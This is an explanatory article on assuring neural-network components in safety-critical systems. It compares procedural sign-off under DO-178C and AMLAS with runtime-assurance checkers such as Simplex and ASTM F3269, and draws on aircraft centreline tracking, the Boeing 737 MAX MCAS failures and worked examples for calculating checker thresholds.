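# Independent checkers and procedural sign-off for assuring learned components

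## Learned components, sign-off and checkers

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data, whereas programmers write the instructions for ordinary software from requirements. One much-studied example is a neural network used to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. From pictures taken by a camera on the wing, it estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the line and the angle between its nose and the line. Steering depends on both estimates, so large errors can take the aircraft off the runway.

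Somebody therefore needs grounds for calling the network safe before it steers anything with people aboard, and there are broadly two ways to get them. The first is attestation, or procedural sign-off, in which people review how the developers built and tested the network and then sign a statement that it meets its requirements. The second is a checker, a separate mechanism that monitors the network in operation and overrides it when it goes wrong. Aviation, road transport, industry and nuclear power use both methods, but engineers have not settled how much safety each provides or how independent a checker must be of the component it checks.

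### The centreline-tracking task

The best-known network for this job is TaxiNet, which Boeing supplied to outside researchers. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) defines its two outputs as cross-track error, the aircraft's left-right offset from the centreline, and heading error, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft should always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The pictures usually come from a flight simulator. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), for instance, a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolls down runway 04 of Grant County International Airport at 5 metres a second.

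The network is only the front half of the system. The back half is conventional, and in the Cessna set-up it is a single formula:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the network's estimate of the cross-track position, θ its estimate of the heading error, and φ the steering angle. The formula uses no other information about where the aircraft is. Suppose the network always places the aircraft 1.5 metres too far to the left but gets the heading right. The controller, working as its programmers intended, steers until the estimated offset is zero, so the aircraft settles 1.5 metres to the right of the line. That is the limit of Boeing's requirement.

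Versions of the task differ considerably. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes an industrial network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) counts a failure only when the offset exceeds 8 metres or the heading error exceeds 35 degrees, a far looser limit than Boeing's. Researchers still use the task. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), for example, takes its pictures from a small simulated robot on a taxiway.

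### Why conventional software assurance does not fit

Developers of airborne software follow guidance known as DO-178C. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, summarizes its purpose as ensuring that software does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Developers trace each piece of code to a requirement and write test cases from the requirements to check that the software does what it should. They then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised, because code that no test reached may do something the requirements don't specify. For the most critical software, the tests must also produce every possible outcome of each decision in the code and of each condition within a decision.

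Tracing requirements to code does not work for a neural network. Its program code is mostly a routine for multiplying and adding, which looks much the same whether the network finds centrelines or sorts photographs of birds. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "stay within 1.5 metres". Code coverage is also a poor guide, because processing one image runs nearly all of that routine. A single test can therefore come close to full coverage while showing almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image. Some researchers count activated neurons instead of lines of code, but Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, judges that measure easy to satisfy and not very meaningful.

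Goodloe, who works at NASA, traces both problems to the lack of what he calls an actionable specification, a statement of the intended behaviour precise enough to test against. In his example, the developer of a bird classifier may have gigabytes of pictures but no specification of a hummingbird. The centreline task is slightly different because geometry fixes the right answer for every position of the aircraft, and a simulator can supply it. But nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as a runway seen from two metres to the left, at dusk, with a wet surface.

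According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on the assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should produce an output between theirs. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study, reports how much the training data can affect performance. A network trained only on afternoon pictures had a squared error of 3.3 on afternoon pictures and 68.9 on night pictures. A network trained on all conditions had a squared error of 15.7 on night pictures. The difference between the networks was their training pictures, so a reviewer who read only the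 program code could not have told them apart.

Goodloe thinks engineers can still adapt the established methods where they have an actionable specification, as they do for collision avoidance. Even where the component has no such specification, the system around it may have one. For example, engineers can test whether the aircraft is within 1.5 metres of the centreline without specifying how the component should interpret pixels.

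### What goes in, what comes out, and when

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international vocabulary, defines attestation as issuing a statement that specified requirements have been shown to be met. A reviewer considers whether the evidence, which includes the requirements, test results and records of where the training data came from, is suitable and adequate. Someone then decides whether the requirements are met, and a signed statement is issued. The statement is a declaration if the provider signs for its own product and a certification if an independent third party signs. It is issued before release, though a body may repeat its assessment later to keep the statement valid. The statement determines whether the network may be used on the aircraft, but it doesn't affect how the network responds when sunlight hits the lens once the aircraft is moving.

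A checker acts at that moment. It evaluates the network's inputs, its outputs, or their effects on the aircraft, and can block the network's command or hand control to a recovery function, a simpler behaviour that engineers have been able to assure, such as braking to a halt. The usual name for this arrangement is runtime assurance. Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace built checkers for the centreline task that estimate the cross-track error from satellite navigation, inertial sensors and conventional edge detection. Such a checker needs a stated property to check. Goodloe points out that software can verify during operation that an aircraft has stayed inside a defined area, but not that a classifier has correctly identified a Persian cat.

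The two methods work together, since a checker is also a piece of engineering that somebody has to sign for. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes the monitor in such an architecture as traditional software with its own certification. A checker is attractive because it moves the burden of sign-off from the network, which conventional methods do not fit, to a program that they do fit. Whether this succeeds depends on whether engineers can define a monitor and a safe fallback that are easier to verify than the network, a question Cofer himself raises. If the checker needs its own neural network to interpret the image, it presents the same sign-off problem as the original network.

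Remote attestation is a cryptographic proof of which software a device is running. It has little in common with procedural sign-off beyond the word "attestation". In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe how a device produces evidence about its own state, a verifier appraises the evidence against reference values, and a third party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. Typically each layer of software measures the next before starting it, from the read-only memory up to the operating system. Applied to the centreline network, this could establish that the aircraft's computer had loaded the exact weights file that the reviewers signed for. This matters because a signature on one version does not cover any other. But remote attestation does not test how well the network performs, so a bad network can still pass.

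### Three kinds of independence

Standards and safety arguments often call for "independent" checking, and the word covers at least three different properties.

Organisational independence means that the reviewer is not the developer and does not answer to the developer. When Boeing gave TaxiNet to a team at Berkeley, the team initially looked for failures without being told which pictures Boeing had used for training. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, so a consultant who works under the developer's control still counts as the developer. Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), an informational paper on software tools, requires only that the person who writes certain verification cases should not be the person who developed the tool, so two close colleagues would satisfy it.

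A checker has design independence if its requirements, data, methods or builders differ from the network's, which makes it less likely to share the network's mistakes. Cofer's satellite-navigation monitor estimates the cross-track error by adding up velocity readings, a different method from the network's. But it is only partly independent, because it resets its position from the edge-detection checker, which uses camera pictures. A shadow that misled both the network and the edge detector could therefore cause an error in the monitor's estimate too.

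A checker has runtime independence if no fault in the learned component, or in the platform it runs on, can disable, delay or corrupt the checker. The platform consists of the component's processor, memory, operating software, inputs and timing. Birkholz and colleagues give an example from computer security, in which a watchdog timer in a protected chip forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh proof of the system's health. Malware that has taken over the main processor cannot stop the timer, so withholding the proof leads to a reboot.

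A system can have any one of these properties without the others, as three hypothetical versions of the centreline system show. In the first, the developers run a second copy of their network on the same processor as a "checker", and an outside laboratory reviews the result. The laboratory is organisationally independent, but both copies misread the same night picture and both stop if the processor stops. In the second, the developers write a satellite-navigation checker, run it on the network's own processor and approve it themselves. The checker's design is independent, but a software crash can stop both it and the network, and nobody outside has reviewed either. In the third, the developers put the second copy of the network on its own board, with its own camera and power supply, again with no outside review. This copy keeps running if the first board crashes, but it makes the same mistakes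 as the original.

### Assurance levels

Standards require more rigour when a failure could cause more harm, and an assurance level is a grade of the rigour required. In aviation, the level depends on the severity of the failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance on analysing aircraft systems, distinguishes five classes of failure, from no safety effect to catastrophic. Cars and industrial equipment have their own scales.

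| Field | Name | Least to most demanding | What sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Design assurance level (DAL) | E, D, C, B, A | Severity: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous, catastrophic |
| Road vehicles | Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) | A, B, C, D | Severity of injury, exposure to the situation, and how well people can control it |
| Industry | Safety integrity level (SIL) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | How much risk reduction the safety function must deliver |

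The letters run in opposite directions in aircraft and cars, and the scales can't be converted exactly because they measure different things. A level determines what evidence developers must produce, and does not measure how often a component fails. Paul and colleagues assume level A for their runway system because its failure could be catastrophic with or without a human to override it.

### The question to ask

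Asking whether sign-off or a checker gives stronger assurance makes little sense without specifying the claim being assured, the failures to guard against, and the level of confidence.

"The network is accurate on its test pictures" and "the aircraft stays near the line" are separate claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. The version of TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* had a mean error of about 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading, and none of its estimates for the input pictures fell outside the limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees. The aircraft could still end up outside those limits, because errors affect steering and steering determines the next picture. Conversely, He and Schumann examined two networks with visible flaws, one of which went substantially wrong at large offsets to one side, and both guided the aircraft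 satisfactorily because the controller was robust. A reviewer can sign off on either claim, but a checker that measures the aircraft's position provides evidence only about whether the aircraft stays near the line.

Checkers and sign-off also catch different failures. Such a checker can catch the effect of an unfamiliar picture even if nobody foresaw that picture. It can't catch a mistake in a requirement that it shares with the learned component. If 1.5 metres is too generous for a narrow taxiway, the checker will let the aircraft proceed, and only a person reviewing the requirement is likely to notice. Runtime independence addresses a frozen processor, and remote attestation addresses the loading of the wrong weights file.

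If a system completes n independent test runs without a failure, and the runs are representative of real use, one can be 95% confident that its chance of failing on a run is below about 3/n. He and Schumann's simulated trips down the runway take about three minutes each, so a bound of one failure in a thousand runs needs some 3,000 trips, or 150 hours, which is practical. A bound of one in a billion would take a single simulator about 17,000 years. Adding a checker reduces the testing needed, because an accident then requires the network to err and the checker to miss the error, but only to the extent that the network and the checker fail for different reasons.

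## How procedural sign-off works and what it establishes

The signature on a safety statement comes at the end of a chain of work. For the centreline network, the chain would start with a hazard, such as the aircraft leaving the runway. Engineers use the hazard to derive a requirement for the whole system (stay within 1.5 metres of the line), and from that a requirement for the network, perhaps a maximum error in its estimates under certain conditions of light and weather. They collect and label pictures that cover those conditions, train several networks, choose one, and write down why they chose it. They then test it on pictures not used in training. The independent review, the decision and the signature come only after these steps.

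Each step relies on the ones before it, so an early mistake can pass through the whole chain without producing a visible contradiction. Suppose nobody thinks of night operations when writing the requirements. The developers then collect no night pictures for training or testing, the network passes its tests, and the reviewer receives a complete and consistent file. To find the gap, the reviewer has to compare the requirements with what aircraft actually do, as well as with the other documents.

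### Who signs

ISO/IEC's vocabulary classifies reviewers by their relation to the product. The first party provides the product, and its statement is called a declaration. The second party has an interest in using the product, like an airline that examines the network before buying it, and its statement has no special name. A third party has no such interest, and its statement is called a certification. The vocabulary's examples of second parties include regulators that protect consumers and the public, so an aviation authority's approval seems to be a second-party statement, although people in aviation call it certification.

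A statement applies only within a defined scope, and the body that issued it may suspend or withdraw it if the product no longer meets the requirements. It is meant to convey assurance, but ISO/IEC notes that it is not in itself a legal guarantee.

### What DO-178C asks for

For airborne software, most of the relevant requirements come from DO-178C. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* describes compliance with DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B, as the main route to regulators' approval for about two decades. DO-178C consists largely of objectives, such as having accurate and consistent requirements or a test for every requirement. In its guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European regulator EASA tells applicants to satisfy every objective for the software's assigned level and produce the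 associated records.

The number of objectives grows with the level. Rapita Systems, a company that sells software-testing tools, counts them as follows.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives to meet with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that "with independence" means someone who did not produce an item must verify it. This is a modest form of organisational independence, and more than half of the objectives do not require it even at level A.

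The signatory therefore vouches that the developers met the objectives for the assigned level and that the records show it, which is a narrower claim than that the software is safe. A separate safety process is responsible for checking whether the assigned level and the system requirements are right. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to write out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. Their main observations include the argument's reliance on that separate process and on the system requirements.

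### A neural network at level D

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, of the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, applied the level D objectives to a neural network. Their hypothetical system uses a camera on the aircraft to find airport signs and sort them into mandatory instructions and information. The network is the same in every version of the system, but the assurance level depends on how the aircraft uses the network's output. If the system only reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, a failure has minor effects and level D is enough. They assign level C to a version that can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, and level B or A to one that guides an aircraft without a pilot.

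The team generated pictures in a flight simulator, kept 500, and set aside 30% of those for testing. They added about 50 real pictures from videos of aircraft taxiing. The network had to reach an average precision above 95%, and it exceeded 99% on the simulated and real test pictures together. The study then goes through the 11 level D objectives on development and verification.

| Objectives | What the team did |
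|---|---|
| Write the high-level requirements; check that they are accurate and consistent, comply with the system requirements and trace to them (4) | Treated the training pictures as part of the requirements, and had peers review both the pictures and the text |
| Report requirements that arise during development to the safety assessment (1) | Classed every requirement this way, because no aircraft project stood above them; did no formal safety assessment |
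| Show that the program meets its requirements and copes with abnormal inputs; test every requirement (3) | Tested the network on a PC, and had peers check that each requirement had test pictures |
| Define the software architecture; load the program on the aircraft's computer; show that it is compatible with that computer (3) | Left these out, on the grounds that a neural network needs no new methods here |

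The team concludes that a developer can meet all the necessary level D objectives. However, the study does not cover planning, quality assurance and the other objectives that machine learning hardly affects, and nobody ran the network on an aircraft computer or submitted it to an authority.

The key step is to treat the training pictures as requirements. Reviewers can then apply familiar checks, asking whether the set is accurate and consistent and whether it covers the written conditions. But the pictures are still an incomplete specification, and peer review is easier with 500 pictures than with a set too large for anyone to look through.

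Written requirements also need careful reading. The study defines "precision" as the share of actual signs that the network finds, which machine-learning engineers usually call recall. Reporting signs that aren't there would not lower a network's score on this measure. The team addressed some of that risk separately by testing the network on pictures that had no signs but contained other objects with text on them.

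Testing did uncover faults. The network at first performed worse on the test pictures than the team expected, and they traced most failures to inaccurate labels and to conditions with too few training pictures. They corrected these and retested several times. This improved the network but weakened the test as evidence, because developers who keep adjusting a network until it passes a particular test may fit it to that test. The real pictures were a fresher check, though by the 3/n rule even 50 representative pictures without a miss would not rule out a miss rate of about 6%.

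Some objectives at level C have no good equivalent for a neural network. Developers must verify low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from, and must measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. Dmitriev and colleagues list possible substitutes, including neuron coverage and more realistic test scenarios, but had not finished evaluating them.

In their next attempt, *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) changed the system to aim for level C. They ran two different networks side by side, with a monitor that suppresses the output when the networks disagree. Different people built the networks in different programming languages and trained them on pictures from different flight simulators. They argue that each network then needs only level D, because the monitor should catch a mistake made by only one network. This is an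 example of certification credit, in which one part of the system reduces the evidence that another part needs. The team set how closely the networks must agree on a sign's position so that the system would remain available more than 95% of the time. This threshold determines how often the monitor interrupts, but the number of dangerous errors it lets through depends on how often both networks make the same mistake.

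### What replaces traceability

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method developed at the University of York, uses an argument when developers can't trace requirements to code in the conventional way. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method's six stages, which cover the component's role in the system, its requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developers fill in a template that connects a claim to its evidence and assumptions. Together the templates form a safety case, a structured argument that the component is safe in a particular setting. A report from the research institute SRI points out that safety cases can in principle fit a particular system more closely than fixed guidelines do.

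The York team's main example is a car that must recognise stop signs. The safety requirements set out how the detector must perform on the road. It must find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames that contain one within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. Engineers then translate these into a requirement for the network. Its mean average precision, a standard score that accounts for missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes, must be at least 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.

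The data must also meet requirements for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. In the example, the car will drive in Britain but the pictures come from Germany, so someone has to remove those with signs that British roads don't use. The set also has too few pictures of heavy rain, so the developers add artificial ones. A reviewer can therefore start from the requirement "the car must stop in the rain", find the rainy pictures, and check the network's score on them. The same method would have exposed the gap in the training data for Paul and colleagues' centreline network, which included only afternoon pictures, if someone had listed night among the operating conditions.

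This trail connects hazards to data and test results, but it does not extend to the weights. Under AMLAS, developers record and justify their choices during training, which helps a reviewer judge whether they worked sensibly but not whether training produced the right behaviour. Sign-off therefore depends mostly on verification. Paterson and colleagues insist that the verification data remain separate from development, and that whoever collects them should look for difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk. The sign-classifier team's repeated test rounds would count as internal testing under this scheme, and a reviewer would still want results from pictures that had not influenced the design.

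Translating a safety requirement for the car into a performance requirement for the network can also go wrong. The car sees each sign in many frames, so it can tolerate some missed frames if they are spread across signs. But if a required 95% detection rate applies to all frames together, a detector could find 19 signs in every frame where they appear, miss a twentieth completely, and still pass. The York team asks developers to justify each translation by expert review or simulation, and lists the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question.

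The network installed in the car may differ slightly from the one that passed verification. In the York example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely, so the developers must repeat the verification on that hardware. AMLAS also calls for monitoring after release, because new hazards can appear in use. For instance, clinical use of a system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed that it sometimes detected cancer correctly but marked too little of the tissue, a hazard the original analysis had not included.

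### From a good process to a safe product

The signed statement concerns work that people have already done, whereas passengers care about flights that have not yet taken place. ISO/IEC's vocabulary reflects the difference. Verification can confirm that a claim about past events or results is true, while validation can confirm only that a claim about future use is plausible. To get from one to the other, one needs an argument along these lines:

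1. The developers carried out the activities that the standard lists, and their records are accurate.
2. Those activities prevent or reveal nearly all the dangerous mistakes that developers make with this kind of component.
3. A component that meets its requirements will keep the aircraft safe, because the requirements cover the hazards and the assurance level matches the possible harm.
4. The component in service is the version that the reviewers assessed, and operators use it under the conditions that the developers assumed.
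5. Therefore the component is safe enough to use.

Reviewers are well placed to check the records and to compare the version in service with the one they assessed. It is harder to establish whether the requirements cover the hazards, and under DO-178C that judgement comes largely from the system safety process. The claim that the activities catch nearly all dangerous mistakes is the hardest to support. Holloway and Graydon observe that the warrants in DO-178C, the reasons why a piece of evidence supports a conclusion, are difficult to discern. The claim is weaker still for a learned component, because several of the activities have no equivalent and the substitutes have no long history of use.

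The service record is the best argument for trusting the inference anyway. Goodloe calls civil aviation's safety record exemplary, and aviation software developers have followed these practices for decades. If the objectives were mostly paperwork, certified software would probably cause more accidents than it does. The process also finds faults before release, such as the sign-classifier team's mislabelled pictures, and it creates accountability. A person who has to sign has a reason to ask for missing evidence, and after an accident investigators can establish who approved what and on what grounds.

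But the safety record of conventional avionics reflects the whole way the industry builds aircraft. Developers of critical software follow conservative coding rules that forbid, for example, recursion (code that calls itself). Designers add redundant equipment, and licensed pilots can often recover when something fails. It's hard to tell how much of the safety comes from meeting objectives and how much from these other precautions. A neural network that replaces the pilot's eyes would benefit from fewer of these precautions, so the record is only weak evidence about its safety.

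In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway accept that aviation software has a good record but conclude that little is known about whether the standards work, or even what it would mean for them to work. In particular, nobody has established how to convert rigour into a failure rate. Meeting 69 objectives rather than 62 presumably makes software safer, but there is no accepted formula for how much it reduces failures. Engineers could try to measure the reduction by comparing similar programs at different levels, but serious failures of certified software are so rare that they would need an enormous amount of operating experience to see a difference. Without such a conversion, an assurance level cannot supply the failure rate needed to calculate accident risk.

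Developers also select the evidence for the safety case, which they write for a product they want to sell. They usually train many networks and put forward one that did well. A reviewer who sees only the final file may never learn about failed candidates or poor test results. Separate verification data help, provided that the developers cannot keep trying until they pass. The reviewer may also have a conflict of interest, especially when the developer pays the reviewer's salary.

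### The Boeing 737 MAX

These weaknesses matter less if a reviewer can still catch a dangerous design. Reviewers did not catch one in the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, faulty readings from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air activated software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was conventional software with no learned components, so the difficulty of tracing a requirement to a set of weights played no part.

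The MCAS software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements were dangerous. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash, criticised MCAS for relying on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had countered it. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer, the tail surface that sets the aircraft's pitch, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at a time.

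The sign-off failed first in the hazard assessment. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a less severe category than hazardous or catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. In a 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by commanding the nose-down movement alone, without simulating the sensor failure that could cause it. The test pilots therefore didn't get the alarms and conflicting instrument readings that the crews of the two flights faced. In the argument above, the false premise was that a component that met its requirements would keep the aircraft safe. More testing of the code against those requirements would not have revealed the error.

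The review of Boeing's work should have been a second chance to find the mistake. The FAA lets large manufacturers appoint employees to check and approve much of the certification work on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel convened by the FAA, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS and been too little involved to assess Boeing's proposals independently. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change that made MCAS more powerful, although FAA flight-test staff had.

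Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf also had a conflict of interest, because they had the regulator's authority but depended on the developer for their jobs. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, cited in a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, 39% of those who responded perceived potential undue pressure. These employees lacked organisational independence, but independence alone would not have been enough, because an engineer with no ties to Boeing still could not have questioned a change that nobody had mentioned to them.

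The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the pilots' training. The revised software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It can therefore respond to a faulty sensor during flight, even if the people who signed off on the aircraft did not foresee why the sensor would fail.

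## How a separate checker keeps a system within safe limits

The sensor comparison that Boeing added to MCAS guards against one kind of fault. Runtime assurance applies the same principle to a whole component, so its designers must decide in advance when the checker takes over and what happens next.

### The parts of the architecture

For aircraft, the reference design is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The standards body ASTM International approved this version in 2021 with unmanned aircraft in mind, though parts of it may also suit crewed ones. The architecture has five parts.

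Sensor data first go to the input manager, which checks them before passing them on. It discards or flags values that are out of range, such as a heading of 400 degrees. It also compares readings with each other and with models of how the aircraft moves. If satellite navigation shows the aircraft jumping 30 metres sideways while the inertial sensors register no acceleration, at least one of them is wrong. Checking whether a camera image is good enough to interpret is harder and needs different methods.

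The next part is the unassured function, which ASTM calls the complex function. It can be anything that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, including a neural network, a commercial car part or a human pilot. In the centreline system, the unassured function is the network and the steering formula that depends on it.

The safety monitor evaluates the network's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both. When it detects that the aircraft is heading out of its safe state, it selects a recovery function and signals the switch. The switch lets exactly one source control the aircraft at any moment. The recovery function must have a command ready when the monitor selects it.

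Every part except the complex function has to be assured. Designers set the level of assurance based on how severe a failure of the complex function would be, so if the network could cause a catastrophe, the parts that guard against it must meet the strictest requirements.

ASTM distinguishes two boundaries. The predefined bounds are the limits the aircraft must never cross, and if it crosses them, the whole arrangement has failed. The trigger threshold lies inside these bounds, and crossing it starts a recovery. The space between the two gives the recovery function room to work.

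Designers must also calculate the system's coverage, the set of situations in which it can be relied on:

coverage = (situations where some monitor can detect the problem) ∩ (situations where some recovery function can deal with it)

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. Suppose the satellite-navigation monitor works in fog and sunshine, but engineers have proved the braking only on dry concrete. The coverage then includes a dry runway in fog but not an icy runway in sunshine, where the monitor would detect the drift but the brakes might not stop it. ASTM forbids using the system outside its coverage and advises designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for designing the complex function well.

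### Simplex

This layout descends from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list but prevent it from adding, deleting or altering items. A simple verified program then goes through the result once to check that it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if the fast program has bugs.

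When a learned component controls a vehicle, there is often no quick way to tell whether a command is correct. A steering angle, for example, doesn't show whether the network read the runway properly. Sha's checker instead tests whether the simple controller could still stabilise the system after the command takes effect. If it couldn't, the checker rejects the command. Otherwise it accepts the command, even though the command may be mediocre.

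Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the 777 should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

The scheme depends on three properties that engineers have to verify. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple component, the simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly despite all the faults the designers assumed could occur. The first two concern runtime independence.

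### When the checker has to act

A system can be within its limits now and still be unable to avoid breaking them later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car still satisfies the rule "don't hit the wall", but braking can't prevent a crash. The paper therefore separates the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule at present, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the system can keep satisfying the rules.

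A car that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v, so at distance d from a wall it is within the safe set as long as v² is no more than 2d. At 10 metres, the highest safe speed is about 4.47 metres per second.

The checker makes decisions at intervals, so it has to act before the car reaches that boundary. Suppose it runs ten times a second, and the main controller commands full acceleration when the car is 10 metres from the wall and travelling at 4.4 metres a second. If the checker allowed the command, a tenth of a second later the car would be travelling at 4.5 metres a second with about 9.6 metres left, and it would need 10.1 metres to stop. The checker has to reject the command now, while braking would still stop the car about 30 centimetres short of the wall.

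The rule in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) is therefore about the next state:

- predict the state one interval ahead if the system carries out the main controller's command;
- if that state is in the safe set, pass the command on unchanged;
- otherwise, send the backup controller's command instead.

The checker keeps the system safe indefinitely, provided that the system starts in the safe set and that the backup controller, once in charge, keeps it there. The checker accepts a command only if it predicts that the next state will be safe, and otherwise the backup controller keeps the system in the safe set. The next state is therefore safe in either case, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The argument doesn't depend on how the main controller chose its command, so it works even for a neural network that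 nobody understands.

Calculating the whole safe set in advance is often impractical for a complicated system. Hobbs and colleagues describe a checker that instead simulates a recovery for each proposed command. It computes where the command would lead, then simulates the backup controller from there. It accepts the command only if the simulated system obeys every limit on the way and ends in a state known to be safe, such as at rest. This needs more computing during operation, and small errors in the model matter more as the simulated recovery gets longer.

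Simulation also relaxes ASTM's requirement for an assured recovery function. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even an unverified program can propose recovery paths if a trustworthy checker tests each one. When the program fails to find a new safe path, the vehicle follows the last path that passed. Developers must then show that the checker and its model of the vehicle can be trusted.

The weak point in either version is the model, which cannot exactly predict the gusts, wet concrete and sensor errors that real aircraft encounter. Engineers can allow for these by requiring the recovery to succeed for every disturbance up to a stated size. This makes the safe set smaller, and the guarantee still doesn't cover larger disturbances.

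### A worked threshold for the centreline

The same reasoning gives a trigger threshold for an aircraft on a runway. Suppose a hypothetical aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, the checker's position estimate may be wrong by 1 metre, and the aircraft travels at 10 metres a second. Its nose may point up to 5 degrees away from the centreline, and the system needs 4 seconds to detect a problem and complete the recovery.

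At 5 degrees, the aircraft drifts sideways by 10 × sin(5°), or about 0.87 metres, every second. Over 4 seconds that comes to about 3.5 metres. The threshold is the limit minus the position error and the drift:

10 − 1 − 10 · sin(5°) · 4 ≈ 5.5 metres

The checker should intervene when it estimates that the aircraft is 5.5 metres from the line. This estimate can be wrong by 1 metre in either direction. In the worst case, the aircraft is actually 6.5 metres from the line, drifts another 3.5 metres during the recovery, and ends at the 10-metre limit. The checker may also stop an aircraft that is only 4.5 metres from the line.

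| Change from the basic case | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 m |
| Recovery takes 6 seconds instead of 4 | 3.8 m |
| Position error is 3 metres instead of 1 | 3.5 m |
| Both of these changes | 1.8 m |
| Heading error is 10 degrees instead of 5 | 2.1 m |
| Speed is 5 metres a second instead of 10 | 7.3 m |

Each extra second of delay lowers the threshold by 0.87 metres, and each extra metre of position error lowers it by one metre. If recovery took a little over 10 seconds, the threshold would reach zero and the checker would have to stop an aircraft that was exactly on the line.

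The 4 seconds must therefore cover everything from crossing the threshold to the end of the recovery. ASTM's list includes noticing the crossing, choosing a recovery function, starting it, switching to it and carrying it out. The wait for the next check also counts, and it can last up to a second if the checker runs once a second, or up to a tenth of a second if it runs ten times a second.

The formula overestimates the drift if the aircraft brakes, because it assumes full speed throughout. If the aircraft brakes steadily to a halt during the last 3 of the 4 seconds, it drifts only 2.2 metres and the threshold could rise to 6.8 metres. But the formula can also underestimate the drift, because a faulty network can keep turning the nose away from the line while the checker reacts, so a heading error of 5 degrees may become 10. Designers therefore need to monitor the heading as well as the position,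 or limit how fast the network can turn the aircraft.

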